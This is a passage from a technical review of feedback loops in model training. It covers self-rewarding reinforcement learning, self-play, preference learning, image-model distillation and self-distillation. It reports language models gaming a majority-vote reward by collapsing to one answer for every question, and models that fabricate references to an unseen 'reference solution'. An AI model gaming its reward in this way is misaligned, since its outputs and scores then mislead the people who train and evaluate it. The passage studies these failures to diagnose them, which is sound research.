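*RDumb* (2023) resets the model to its original weights at regular intervals. This leaves the loop gain unchanged but limits how long an error can grow. An error that grows by 1 per cent per update becomes about 21,000 times larger in 1,000 updates, but only 2.7 times larger in 100. The reset also discards whatever the model has usefully learned. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports large drops in accuracy right after each reset, and notes that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case. It also finds the long-run problem in newer methods with EMA teachers, even though those teachers should in theory have prevented it.

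### Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

*TTRL* (2025) uses majority voting to set rewards in reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

The early gains can be large. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of a 64-way vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. After training, the model's average single answer was more accurate than the original model's vote. The model could not have achieved this by just learning to reproduce the labels from that original vote.

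Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same model for longer, using 32 solutions per problem. On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as it did with true labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 per cent of the final performance reached with true labels, and then collapsed while the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. The model's responses had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

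This collapse earns the reward because identical answers always agree. The reasoning may remain partly intact. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from step 846 of training Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. The model worked out the mass of sugar needed for a solution and the maximum speed of a wheel, then gave 0 as its final answer to both questions. Every other attempt also ended in 0, so the reward was 1.

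In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the problem by varying the sampling temperature, batch size, number of solutions and strength of the pull towards the original model. They did this for majority voting and for four rewards based on the model's confidence. Nearly every setting eventually failed. Even their most stable combination for Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

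The starting model made a large difference. In majority-vote training on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and the reward accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B was near zero by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80 per cent throughout. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time with a confidence reward. On 22 of 25 problems, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether or not that answer was right.

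### Why collapse depends on the number of problems

The worked example explains why a model becomes certain of a wrong answer to one question, but not why it gives the same answer to every question. He et al. found that this second failure depended on the size of the training set. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more consistently failed. Shafayat et al. also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of a single mathematics competition. The model settled on one answer to each problem and then had nothing more to learn from the votes.

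Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation using yes-or-no problems and three votes. Each problem has a parameter of its own, and all the problems share one more, such as a general preference for "yes". The log-odds of answering yes to problem i are

z(i) = u(i) + lambda × v,

where u(i) belongs to the problem, v is shared, and lambda is the strength of the sharing. If a is the probability of answering yes, voting pushes the log-odds at an average speed proportional to F = a(1 − a)(2a − 1). This is also the change in p per round in the worked example, with a in place of p.

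With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives signals from all of them. Adding problems therefore makes the model settle on an answer to each one more slowly, but doesn't slow the growth of a shared preference. When a is between 0.21 and 0.79, a small common push towards "yes" changes the votes so that they strengthen the push. Outside that range, the votes counteract it. Because a larger training set keeps problems undecided for longer, the shared preference has more time to become dominant.

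In Ding's simulations, collapse begins when lambda² × N × log(F*/F0) reaches about 2.6, where F0 is the initial size of F and F*, about 0.096, is its value at the edge of the undecided range. If half the problems start at a = 0.62 and half at 0.38, the critical value of N is about 489 for lambda = 0.1 and 122 for lambda = 0.2. These lambdas are only illustrative, since Ding's model does not give a value for a real language model.

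Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. This supports the mechanism, but the theory's predictions from the network's initial state were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. Adding a bonus for varied answers across a batch stopped the drift towards one answer, but the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered.

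*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also attributes the problem to voting combined with shared parameters. Its remedy is to block the gradient from the final answer, so the reward can change only the reasoning that leads to that answer.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Wrong labels often do less harm than the worked example suggests. *CoRE* (2026) points out that a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose that out of ten attempts, three give 12, one gives the correct answer, 7, and six each give a different wrong answer. The vote wrongly picks 12, but those six attempts still correctly receive no reward.

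The effects of wrong labels can also cancel out across problems. Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from majority-vote labels and true labels on the same solutions, using five models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights. Averaged over many problems, the two updates pointed in the same direction to within measurement error. A problem's own label accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem, because the other problems in the batch moved the shared weights much more.

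The effect of the errors depended on whether they had a common direction. Flipping 30 per cent of the true rewards at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged, but flipping about the same share by a rule that favoured certain response lengths made the update point slightly away from the correct one.

Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, although none of the 13 was a training problem chosen for repair. True labels still worked better, raising the accuracy of a 64-way vote on MATH-500 from 74.7 to 84.5 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent for majority labels.

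These results are compatible with a later collapse. In Ding's model, a shared error can start tiny and then grow, and Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps already added up slightly faster than independent errors would. Their run was also far shorter than the 400 to 600 steps that Shafayat and colleagues needed to reach the peak. Measuring shared error at step 300 or 500 of a run that later fails would show whether it grows before the collapse.

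He and colleagues found a similar benefit from wrong labels on a small scale. They trained on 32 problems where the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. Soon the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet scores on two separate mathematics tests improved. The model may have learned something general, such as how to lay out a solution, while becoming more confident in those wrong answers.

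### Slower labellers and frozen ones

Letting an older model do the voting can weaken the loop. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has a version in which an EMA teacher writes its own solutions and their majority answer becomes the student's label. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) gives the equations for this version. In the worked example, this only slows the loop. When the model copies every vote at once, its distance from the balance point doubles about every 1.7 rounds at first. With an EMA labeller and alpha = 0.01, doubling takes about 141 rounds, but a model that starts below 0.5 still ends up at zero.

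The other version of *Co-rewarding* takes labels from votes on a rephrased question. A mistake caused by the original wording may then fail to win the vote. The paper reports that, for three Qwen models, the accuracy of these votes stayed stable while the accuracy of ordinary majority voting declined sharply. A misconception that affects answers to both wordings would presumably still produce wrong labels.

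With a frozen labeller, the student's answers don't affect its future labels. In the worked example, if all the votes came from the original model, p would move to 0.65 or 0.35 and stop there. Shafayat and colleagues collected majority labels from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. They found that training on these labels was much more stable than training on labels from the current model, and that performance was comparable.

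Wilson and colleagues' results are less favourable to frozen labels. They found that the original model's labels were nearly as accurate as the current model's but produced far less of the update that true labels would have given. This finding is about the strength of individual updates, while the other is about the result of a long run. Frozen labels may therefore be slower to learn from but safer over a long run.

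### Checking the vote and choosing the questions

Several recent methods try to identify or correct bad votes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the size of each problem's majority and how often the winning answer changes, in order to intervene before the right answer disappears. These signals come from the model, so they can't reveal cases where the model was confidently wrong from the start.

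Outside information can correct wrong labels that majority voting would reinforce. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check solutions, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before it gains more votes. *TRUER* (2026) trains a separate corrector on a limited set of labelled problems, emphasizing cases where the majority is wrong and a minority is right. It improved on plain majority voting in every configuration tested, though training with true labels remained better. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) combines some labelled data with selected pseudo-labels. The accuracy of its pseudo-labels rose over three rounds, so label accuracy does not have to fall when training includes some true labels.

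The problem gets worse when a model also writes its own questions. In R-Zero, one model sets problems and another learns to solve them, using majority votes as labels. He et al. explain that the question-setter gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50 per cent confident. At that level of confidence on a yes-or-no question, the majority label is no better than a coin flip.

*AERO* (2026) measured the accuracy of majority labels over five rounds of a similar process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. By the last round, only 35 per cent were correct. The paper attributes the decline to harder questions, so the decline doesn't prove that the solver was getting worse. The solver would still have been training mostly on wrong answers, though. *AERO*'s own labelling method was more accurate than majority voting in every round, although its accuracy also fell. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal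 Human Supervision* (2025) instead gives the question-setter a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the solver's training.

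## What if the target reacts to the student, as an opponent or a critic does?

Training on a wrong pseudo-label tends to reinforce the error, whereas an opponent adapts to exploit whatever the student has just learned. When training against an opponent fails, the usual result is an endless cycle. Some image generators learn from a critic, a second network that tracks the student's current output, and training suffers when the critic adapts too slowly.

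### Cycling in self-play

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself and chooses rock slightly too often. The copy gains by playing more paper. Scissors then becomes the best reply, and after that rock again. A test like AlphaGo Zero's, which accepted a new network only if it beat the old one, would not stop this cycle, because each new strategy beats the one before it. The programs avoid the cycle if both play the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, that means playing each move a third of the time.

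In the simplest model of this, each player is a single number and the equilibrium is at zero:

x ← x + eta × y

y ← y − eta × x

Both lines use the values from before the step. Each step moves the pair at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so the pair circles it. With eta = 0.1, a full circle takes about 63 steps, and the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5 per cent per step, or 37 per cent per circle. A smaller eta slows this growth but does not stop it.

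*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) proves that a widely used family of learning rules cycles in a broad class of games. If the equilibrium requires players to randomise over all their moves, their strategies keep returning close to where they started. The average strategy over time converges, but averaging the behaviour of many past neural networks is difficult.

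A pull towards a fixed reference strategy stops the cycling. In the two-number model, each player also moves a fraction eta × c of the way towards its reference value at every step, where c is the strength of the pull.

| Strength of the pull, c | Error factor per step | Resting point's distance from equilibrium, as a share of the reference's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.005 | No resting point |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 10% |
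| 0.5 | 0.955 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.806 | 89% |

A stronger pull makes the players settle faster, but in the wrong place. With c = 0.5 and a reference at x = 1, y = 0, they settle at x = 0.2, y = −0.4.

### Moving the reference once the players have settled

Perolat and colleagues' remedy, regularised Nash dynamics, keeps the benefit of the pull without its error. It lowers a player's reward for choosing a move more often than the reference does, and raises it when the opponent does so. The players train on this modified game until their strategies stop changing. Their solution then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. The paper proves that these solutions converge to the equilibrium of the original game. In the two-number model with c = 0.5, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 0.45, so six rounds bring it below 1 per cent of its starting value.

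This is a periodic refresh, and its timing matters because a reference that has just moved to the players' position exerts no pull on them. It starts to correct them only as they move away.

| Steps between moves of the reference | Factor by which the distance changes per move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 |
| 5 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.33 |
| Until the players settle | 0.45 |

Moving the reference at every step has the same result as having no reference, but an exact solution is unnecessary. After 40 steps, the players are still swinging around their resting point and happen to be closer to the equilibrium than that point is.

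Lag helps only in the reference. If there is no reference and each player responds to an EMA of the other with alpha = 0.1, the distance grows by 3.2 per cent per step instead of 0.5 per cent, because each player is responding to a strategy that the other has already moved away from.

DeepMind researchers used regularised Nash dynamics to train DeepNash, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. The example starts from a reference strategy that shows heads 99.9 per cent of the time. In the first solution, one player shows heads 90 per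 cent of the time and the other 26 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives 47 and 39 per cent in the second round, and 48 and 50 per cent in the third.

DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked Stratego games against strong human players on Gravon, an online games site, and ranked third there. It also won more than 97 per cent of its games against earlier Stratego programs. It learned entirely from self-play and did not search ahead during play. It moved the reference after a fixed number of learning steps, without checking whether the players had settled, and blended the old reference gradually into the new one. DeepNash also filtered out very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes, so its record does not measure the effect of the moving reference alone.

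### Human preferences that form a cycle

A similar game can arise when language models learn from human preferences. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model to give each response a score. But no set of scores can represent a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A.

A population can have such preferences even if every individual is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses and three equally common types of people. Each type has a firm preference within one pair of responses and is indifferent within the other two pairs. Overall, people prefer the second response to the first, the first to the third and the third to the second, each time by two to one. If the first type falls to 30 per cent of the population and the others rise to 35 per cent each, a reward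 model scores the first response slightly higher than the other two. A language model trained to maximise that score would always give the first response. At the Nash equilibrium, it would give the three responses 35, 35 and 30 per cent of the time, respectively.

Munos and colleagues train a preference model that reads two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. They then reward the student's response according to its chance of beating an opponent's. In one version, Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current student and the initial model. In another, Nash-EMA, the opponent's weights are an EMA of the student's. They prove that, for a simplified model that stores each probability separately, the final student in Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium, so past students don't need to be averaged.

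*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a version of Nash-MD won 59.8 per cent of comparisons with the same model trained by RLHF on a summarisation task, as judged by another language model. This is moderate evidence for the method as a whole. It is weak evidence about cycling, because the two methods differ in what they optimise as well as in how they choose an opponent.

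Nash-MD keeps its reference fixed, so it converges to the equilibrium of a modified game, as the two-number model does. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, therefore apply the moving reference to language models and prove that the solutions converge to the equilibrium of the original preference game. They report that this substantially improves the models' performance. *COMAL* (2024) uses the same cycle and specifies that the reference moves when the student can make no further progress against it.

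*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple self-play method converges, but the proof suggests that its stability may be limited. The paper adds a proximal-point scheme, which solves a series of problems that each keep the student near its previous solution, and tests it on language models. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that the final strategy can converge quickly without being pulled toward an earlier solution. With a suitable learning rule, a reference may therefore be unnecessary, at least in games small enough for the theory to cover.

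*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the approach by deliberately exploring new responses and removing the need to train a separate preference model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash learning to image generators.

### A critic that must describe the current student

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in dozens or hundreds of steps. Distribution matching distillation (DMD) trains a student to do this in one or a few steps. It compares the student's images with the teacher's as two populations, so the student does not have to reproduce any particular teacher image.

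The comparison uses a quantity called the score, the direction in which a small change to a noisy image would make it more probable. A frozen teacher gives the score for the teacher's images. The score for the student's images is unknown, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the student's outputs. For a student with weights theta that generates the image G, the gradient of the loss is

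−average of (teacher's score − critic's score) × dG/dtheta.

The teacher's score pulls the student towards images that are common under the teacher. Subtracting the critic's score pushes the student away from images it already produces too often. When the student's distribution of images matches the teacher's, the scores cancel and the student stops changing.

Suppose each image is a single number, such as its brightness. The teacher's images have mean 0, the student's have mean m, and both follow a bell curve with variance 1. At brightness x, the teacher's score is −x and the student's is −(x − m). Their difference is −m, which moves the student's mean towards zero. But if the critic still believes that the mean is c, the difference is −c. The student's update then depends entirely on where the critic believes the student to be:

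m ← m − eta × c

c ← c + alpha × (m − c)

If the student started too bright, c is still positive when m reaches zero, so the student becomes too dark before the critic catches up. The table uses eta = 0.5 and a critic that closes a tenth of the gap with each of its own updates.

| Critic updates per student update | Error factor per student update | Student updates to halve the error | Total updates to halve the error |
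|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 27 | 54 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 6 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 3.5 | 39 |

Lag can therefore help when the target feeds the student's errors back to the student, because fewer of them return at once, but it hurts when the target is meant to describe the current student.

Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, observed this kind of oscillation in real training. The original DMD needed an extra loss that trained the student to reproduce particular teacher images. Preparing those images for the large text-to-image model SDXL would have taken about 700 days on one A100 processor, more than four times the computation of their whole training run. When they removed this loss, the average brightness of the student's images kept rising and falling periodically. They attributed this to the critic failing to keep up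 with changes in the student.

DMD2 updates the critic five times for each student update. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On small ImageNet images, removing the extra loss worsened the FID from 2.62 to 3.48, and the additional critic updates brought it back to 2.61. Training was very stable with ten critic updates per student update, but considerably slower. Raising the critic's learning rate fivefold worked less well than updating the critic five times as often. Adding a further loss based on real images reduced the FID to 1.51.

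The brightness model has the same trade-off, though its best value of about five depends on the chosen learning rates. Unlike Yin and colleagues' unstable run, the model always settles eventually. Sampling noise may have kept that run's swings going, or the critic's errors may have been more complicated than a simple delay.

### When more critic updates are not enough

Five critic updates per student update were too few for larger models. *SenseFlow* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distilled Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator with 8 billion weights, and the FID still oscillated severely with 20. To counter this, the method mixes a small fraction of the student's weights into the critic after every student update. The formula is the same as for an EMA teacher, but its purpose here is the opposite, to bring the critic closer to the current student than learning from the student's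 images does alone. The weights can be mixed because the student and critic both start as copies of the teacher.

With this mixing, training was much smoother at only five critic updates. With another component of the method removed, the mixing improved the FID, measured here against the teacher's images, from 43.84 to 17.00. It added less than 1 per cent to this model's training time.

A critic can also be too small to describe the student accurately. In *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained students from teachers of seven sizes, from 33 million to 951 million weights. With the smallest student and critic, a moderately larger teacher helped, but the largest made training collapse, which they define as an FID that never falls below 100. Every collapse in their experiments involved a critic smaller than its teacher.

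| Teacher and critic | FID, one-step student | FID, four-step student |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest teacher, smallest critic | 34.0 | 29.9 |
| Largest teacher, smallest critic | 247.2 | 281.4 |
| The same, with 16 times the default critic learning rate | 52.5 | 42.9 |
| Largest teacher, largest critic | 21.4 | 14.7 |

The faster learning rate prevented the collapse, but the resulting student was worse than the one from the smallest teacher. More frequent updates sped up early training and prevented some collapses, but a larger critic reached a better FID in the end. Warming up a small critic on the student's images before distillation did not help. Wu and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rates for each pair and acknowledge that other settings might stabilise a small critic.

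They also distilled the same teachers by two methods that use fixed targets. Neither method collapsed with any teacher, and the benefit of a larger teacher levelled off. This suggests the collapses came from the interaction between student and critic. A large teacher was harmful only when the student's updates also depended on a critic that described the student poorly.

A student that generates in four steps poses a related difficulty, because its early outputs are blurrier than its later ones and an ordinary critic learns a blend of the outputs from all four steps. Wu and colleagues gave the critic the step that produced each image, which improved the FID of one four-step student from 8.08 to 6.90.

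DMD depends on the difference between two estimated scores, and small errors in each can be large compared with that difference. *DMAD* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difference directly by training a classifier to tell the target's images from the student's. For an ideal classifier, the log-odds that an image belongs to the target is the log of its probability under the target minus the log of its probability under the student. The gradient of this quantity is the difference between the two scores.

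On a small problem with a fixed student and known scores, DMAD's normalised error was 0.144, compared with 1.539 for DMD. With one classifier update per student update, DMAD's one-step student reached an FID of 1.24 on small ImageNet images, and 1.04 with a different classifier design. DMD2's best result was 1.28 after longer training. DMAD's classifier still has to track the student, though DMAD makes this easier. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026), which adds rewards to distribution matching, keeps the original alternation between student and critic updates.

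### Why one consistency model dropped its lagged teacher

A consistency model also generates images in one step, but it learns without a critic. It should turn every noisy version of an image into the same clean image. During training, the student receives a slightly noisier version of an image than the teacher does and learns to match the teacher's output. At the lowest noise level, the model must return its input unchanged, which ties its outputs at all noise levels to real images.

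The original method used an EMA of the student as the teacher. Song and Dhariwal (2023), in *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models*, found a flaw in the theory behind this choice. Their example has a single data value, d, and a model with a single weight, theta, whose correct value is d. Call the teacher's lagged weight theta_old. The influence of the weight on the output is w1 at the teacher's noise level and w2, which is slightly larger, at the student's. The student's output minus the teacher's is then

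w1 × (theta − theta_old) + (w2 − w1) × (theta − d).

Only the second term contains the data, and it shrinks as the two noise levels get closer. The first term comes from the lag and does not shrink. Suppose d = 1, w1 = 0.50 and w2 = 0.51, and the student has risen to 0 while the teacher is still at −0.1. The lag contributes +0.05 and the data −0.01, so the student's output looks 0.04 too high, and training pushes theta down, away from the correct value. With an up-to-date teacher, the difference is −0.01 and training pushes theta up.

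With a finite number of noise levels, this loop can still reach the right answer. Its gain is w1/w2, or 0.98, so it is stable, but fully fitting the target before each refresh removes only 2 per cent of the error. More noise levels bring the gain closer to one. If the teacher is current, multiplying the loss by a larger number can make up for the shrinking data term, but if the teacher lags, doing so also enlarges the unwanted term.

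Song and Dhariwal therefore copied the student into the teacher at every step, still with stop-gradient. This clearly improved image quality under both loss functions they tested. Together with several other changes, it reduced the one-step FID on CIFAR-10 from 8.70 to 2.83, and to 2.51 with a deeper network. They still used an EMA of the student to generate the final images, which doesn't affect the targets.

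They recommend removing the lag only when a consistency model learns directly from data, and say it may remain when a pretrained diffusion model supplies the path between noise levels. Their one-weight example does not explain this exception, since an exact diffusion model would produce the same loss in that example. Not all image generators need a fast teacher. In *PE-OPSD* (2026), where an image model learns from an EMA of itself, the slowest of the moving teachers worked best.

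## What goes wrong when a language model is its own teacher?

In on-policy self-distillation, a language model scores its own answers token by token while its prompt contains privileged context, such as a worked solution. These scores are far more detailed than a single reward for the final answer. But training on them can also teach the student to stop checking its work, to cite a solution it has never seen, or to write much the same response to every question. Updating the teacher along with the student can make these faults worse, though at least some of them can arise even when the teacher is frozen.

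### How a model teaches itself

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduce a method called OPSD, which starts from a set of problems with worked solutions. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student reads a problem and writes a response.
2. The teacher reads the problem, the worked solution and the student's response. It writes nothing itself.
3. At every position in the response, student and teacher each give a next-token distribution for the same partial text.
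4. An update moves the student's distributions towards the teacher's, while stop-gradient holds the teacher's constant.

One of the paper's example problems asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, which is 14. Suppose the student correctly writes that the derivative is 6x + 2, but then evaluates it as 12. The student had given 12 a probability of 0.5 and 14 a probability of 0.4, while the teacher, which has the solution, gives them 0.05 and 0.9. The log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's is −2.3 for 12 and +0.8 for 14, so the update makes the student less likely to write 12 and more likely to write 14. It has little effect on the earlier steps, where the two distributions nearly agree.

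The usual alternative is reinforcement learning with one reward per response. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the student answers the same problem several times. Training then reinforces every token of the responses that score above the group's average and discourages every token of the others. In the example, training would discourage the correct derivative as much as the wrong value. If all the responses are right or all are wrong, the student learns nothing from them.

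When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, within 100 steps more than half the batches gave no signal for this reason. OPSD scored higher on every benchmark after the same number of steps, even though its training responses had at most 1,024 tokens, compared with up to 16,000 for GRPO.

Three versions of self-distillation differ mainly in what they show the teacher:

| Method | What only the teacher sees | Where it comes from |
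|---|---|---|
| OPSD | A worked solution | The training data |
| SDFT | An expert's demonstration | The training data |
| SDPO | Feedback on the response, or another response that succeeded | A test of the answer, or the student |

Shenfeld and colleagues introduced SDFT. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO. In one of its examples, the student writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". With that feedback in its prompt, the same model assigns lower probability to a few tokens of its own answer, without needing a corrected version for comparison.

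SDPO reached 48.8 per cent accuracy on competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2 for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many responses. On science questions and tool use, where the teacher's only hint was a successful response, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6. SDPO adds little time to training because scoring an existing response is much faster than writing a new one.

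The methods also differ in how the student can influence its teacher. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* describes standard OPSD as using a teacher frozen at the initial model. SDFT and SDPO normally update the teacher slowly toward the student. In SDPO, the student can also affect the hint, because it generated the successful response.

### What the student learns from the hint

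Several findings suggest that much of what the student learns from a worked solution is the teacher's manner of writing. Zhao and colleagues found that teacher and student differed far more on a small group of stylistic tokens than on mathematical ones. The stylistic tokens dominated the training signal until the researchers capped how much each vocabulary entry could contribute to the loss.

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher solutions written by a larger model. It made little difference whether those solutions ended in the right answer. Right and wrong solutions pushed the student in nearly the same direction at most tokens. They differed mainly on the final answer, which accounts for little of the loss.

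The solution shown to the teacher may not need to match the problem. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that, on several mathematics benchmarks, a solution to a different problem worked better than the correct one. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) makes the same substitution and concludes that an important part of the signal may come from how extra context changes the teacher's behaviour.

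The content of the hint can still matter. Radevski and colleagues suggest that their student benefited from the larger model's more advanced reasoning, even when that reasoning led to a wrong answer. But if the student mostly copies a writing style, it may copy one that only works for a model that already has the solution.

### Losing the habit of doubt

A model with the solution in its prompt has little reason to express doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that normally reasons at length before answering. They chose 100 mathematics problems that it solved between 12.5 and 50 per cent of the time. They varied the information given to the model and counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

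| What the model sees besides the problem | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Kim and colleagues then trained copies of the model on 800 correct responses. Training on responses written without help reduced accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, only slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent. Training on responses written with the solution in view reduced it to 20.2 per cent, even though those responses were just as correct.

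On-policy self-distillation had a similar effect. Training with SDPO and full solutions lowered the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40 per cent, while GRPO raised it slightly. The teacher and student differed especially strongly where the student began to express doubt. At one form of the token "Hmm", the KL divergence between them was 6.8 times the average.

One AIME problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that its rows and columns add up to given totals. The model trained with SDPO worked out that each column's two digits must add up to 9 but missed that the top row's digits must add up to 8, so it multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. The model trained with GRPO kept checking its work, found the second condition and gave the correct answer, 45.

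Kim and colleagues penalised these words during GRPO training to test whether losing them causes the decline. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. Suppressing doubt therefore probably explains part of the harm. The rest may come from expressions of doubt that the ten words miss, or from something else. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty raised its count of doubt words from 8.8 to 31.4 but did not prevent the decline, and a learning rate ten times lower only delayed it.

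Those runs used a frozen teacher, so the hint can cause this damage even when the teacher doesn't change. When Kim and colleagues switched to an EMA teacher with alpha = 0.05, responses shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the teacher becomes more confident as the student does.

Suppose that at some point in a response the student stops to check its work with probability 0.5, and that seeing the solution divides the odds of checking by four. The teacher, which sees the solution, then checks with probability 0.2. If the teacher is frozen, the student settles at 0.2. If the student replaces the teacher each time it has fitted the target, the probability falls to 0.2, then 0.06, then 0.015. This is the loop with a gain of exactly one. An EMA teacher slows the decline but does not stop it. The published comparison of the two teachers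 covers only one model, but its result is in the direction this account predicts.

With a frozen teacher, feedback through the hint can make the student's responses longer again after they have shortened. In SDPO, a student that writes shorter solutions also gives its teacher shorter hints, which contain less information. The teacher then expresses more doubt, and the student learns to do the same, which lengthens its responses. Kim and colleagues use this to explain why Qwen3-8B's responses became much shorter and then partly recovered their length.

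Expressing less doubt does not always make a model less accurate. On chemistry questions, SDPO shortened responses and improved accuracy faster than GRPO. Those 2,400 questions cover only six main types, so the test questions closely resemble the training ones. Kim and colleagues therefore varied the number of mathematics problems used for training. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores, and its responses were up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. Training on fewer problems hurt performance on unseen problems more, so a high training score can hide this decline.

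These results seem to conflict with the gains in mathematics that Zhao and colleagues report, but the set-ups differ. Qwen3 models can write a long passage of reasoning before answering, or answer directly. Zhao and colleagues turned this reasoning off for the student and on for the teacher, which should lead to more expressions of doubt in the teacher's output than in the student's. When Kim and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose at first and then steadily declined.

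### Citing a solution that the model never saw

In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, which also contains the theorem about teacher drift, Yang and colleagues describe a more visible fault. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads text and images, with a teacher that was given worked solutions. The student began to mention a "reference solution" even though its prompt contained none. In one response, it noted that the reference solution disagreed with its own calculation and started rechecking its work. Such mentions became steadily more common over 100 training steps. Accuracy on separate problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

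Their Theorem 1 explains why the student cannot fully match such a teacher. Imagine averaging the teacher's next-token distribution over all the solutions that might accompany a problem. The theorem splits the loss into two parts:

loss = KL(teacher's average‖student) + I(next token; solution)

The second part, I, is the mutual information between the next token and the solution, given the problem and the text so far. It measures how much the teacher's prediction depends on which solution it has seen. The student cannot see the solution, so the best it can do is match the teacher's average prediction, which reduces the first part to zero but leaves the second unchanged.

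For example, suppose a quadratic equation is paired equally often with two solutions, one that factorises it and one that uses the quadratic formula. At the first step, the teacher gives factorising a probability of 0.9 after seeing the first solution and 0.1 after seeing the second. The student's best prediction is 0.5, which still leaves a loss of 0.37.

This remaining loss could do harm through its gradients. When the student gives factorising a probability of 0.5, the gradient for that logit is −0.4 with the first solution and +0.4 with the second. These cancel on average, but each training example contains only one solution, so the student keeps getting updates that depend on information missing from its input.

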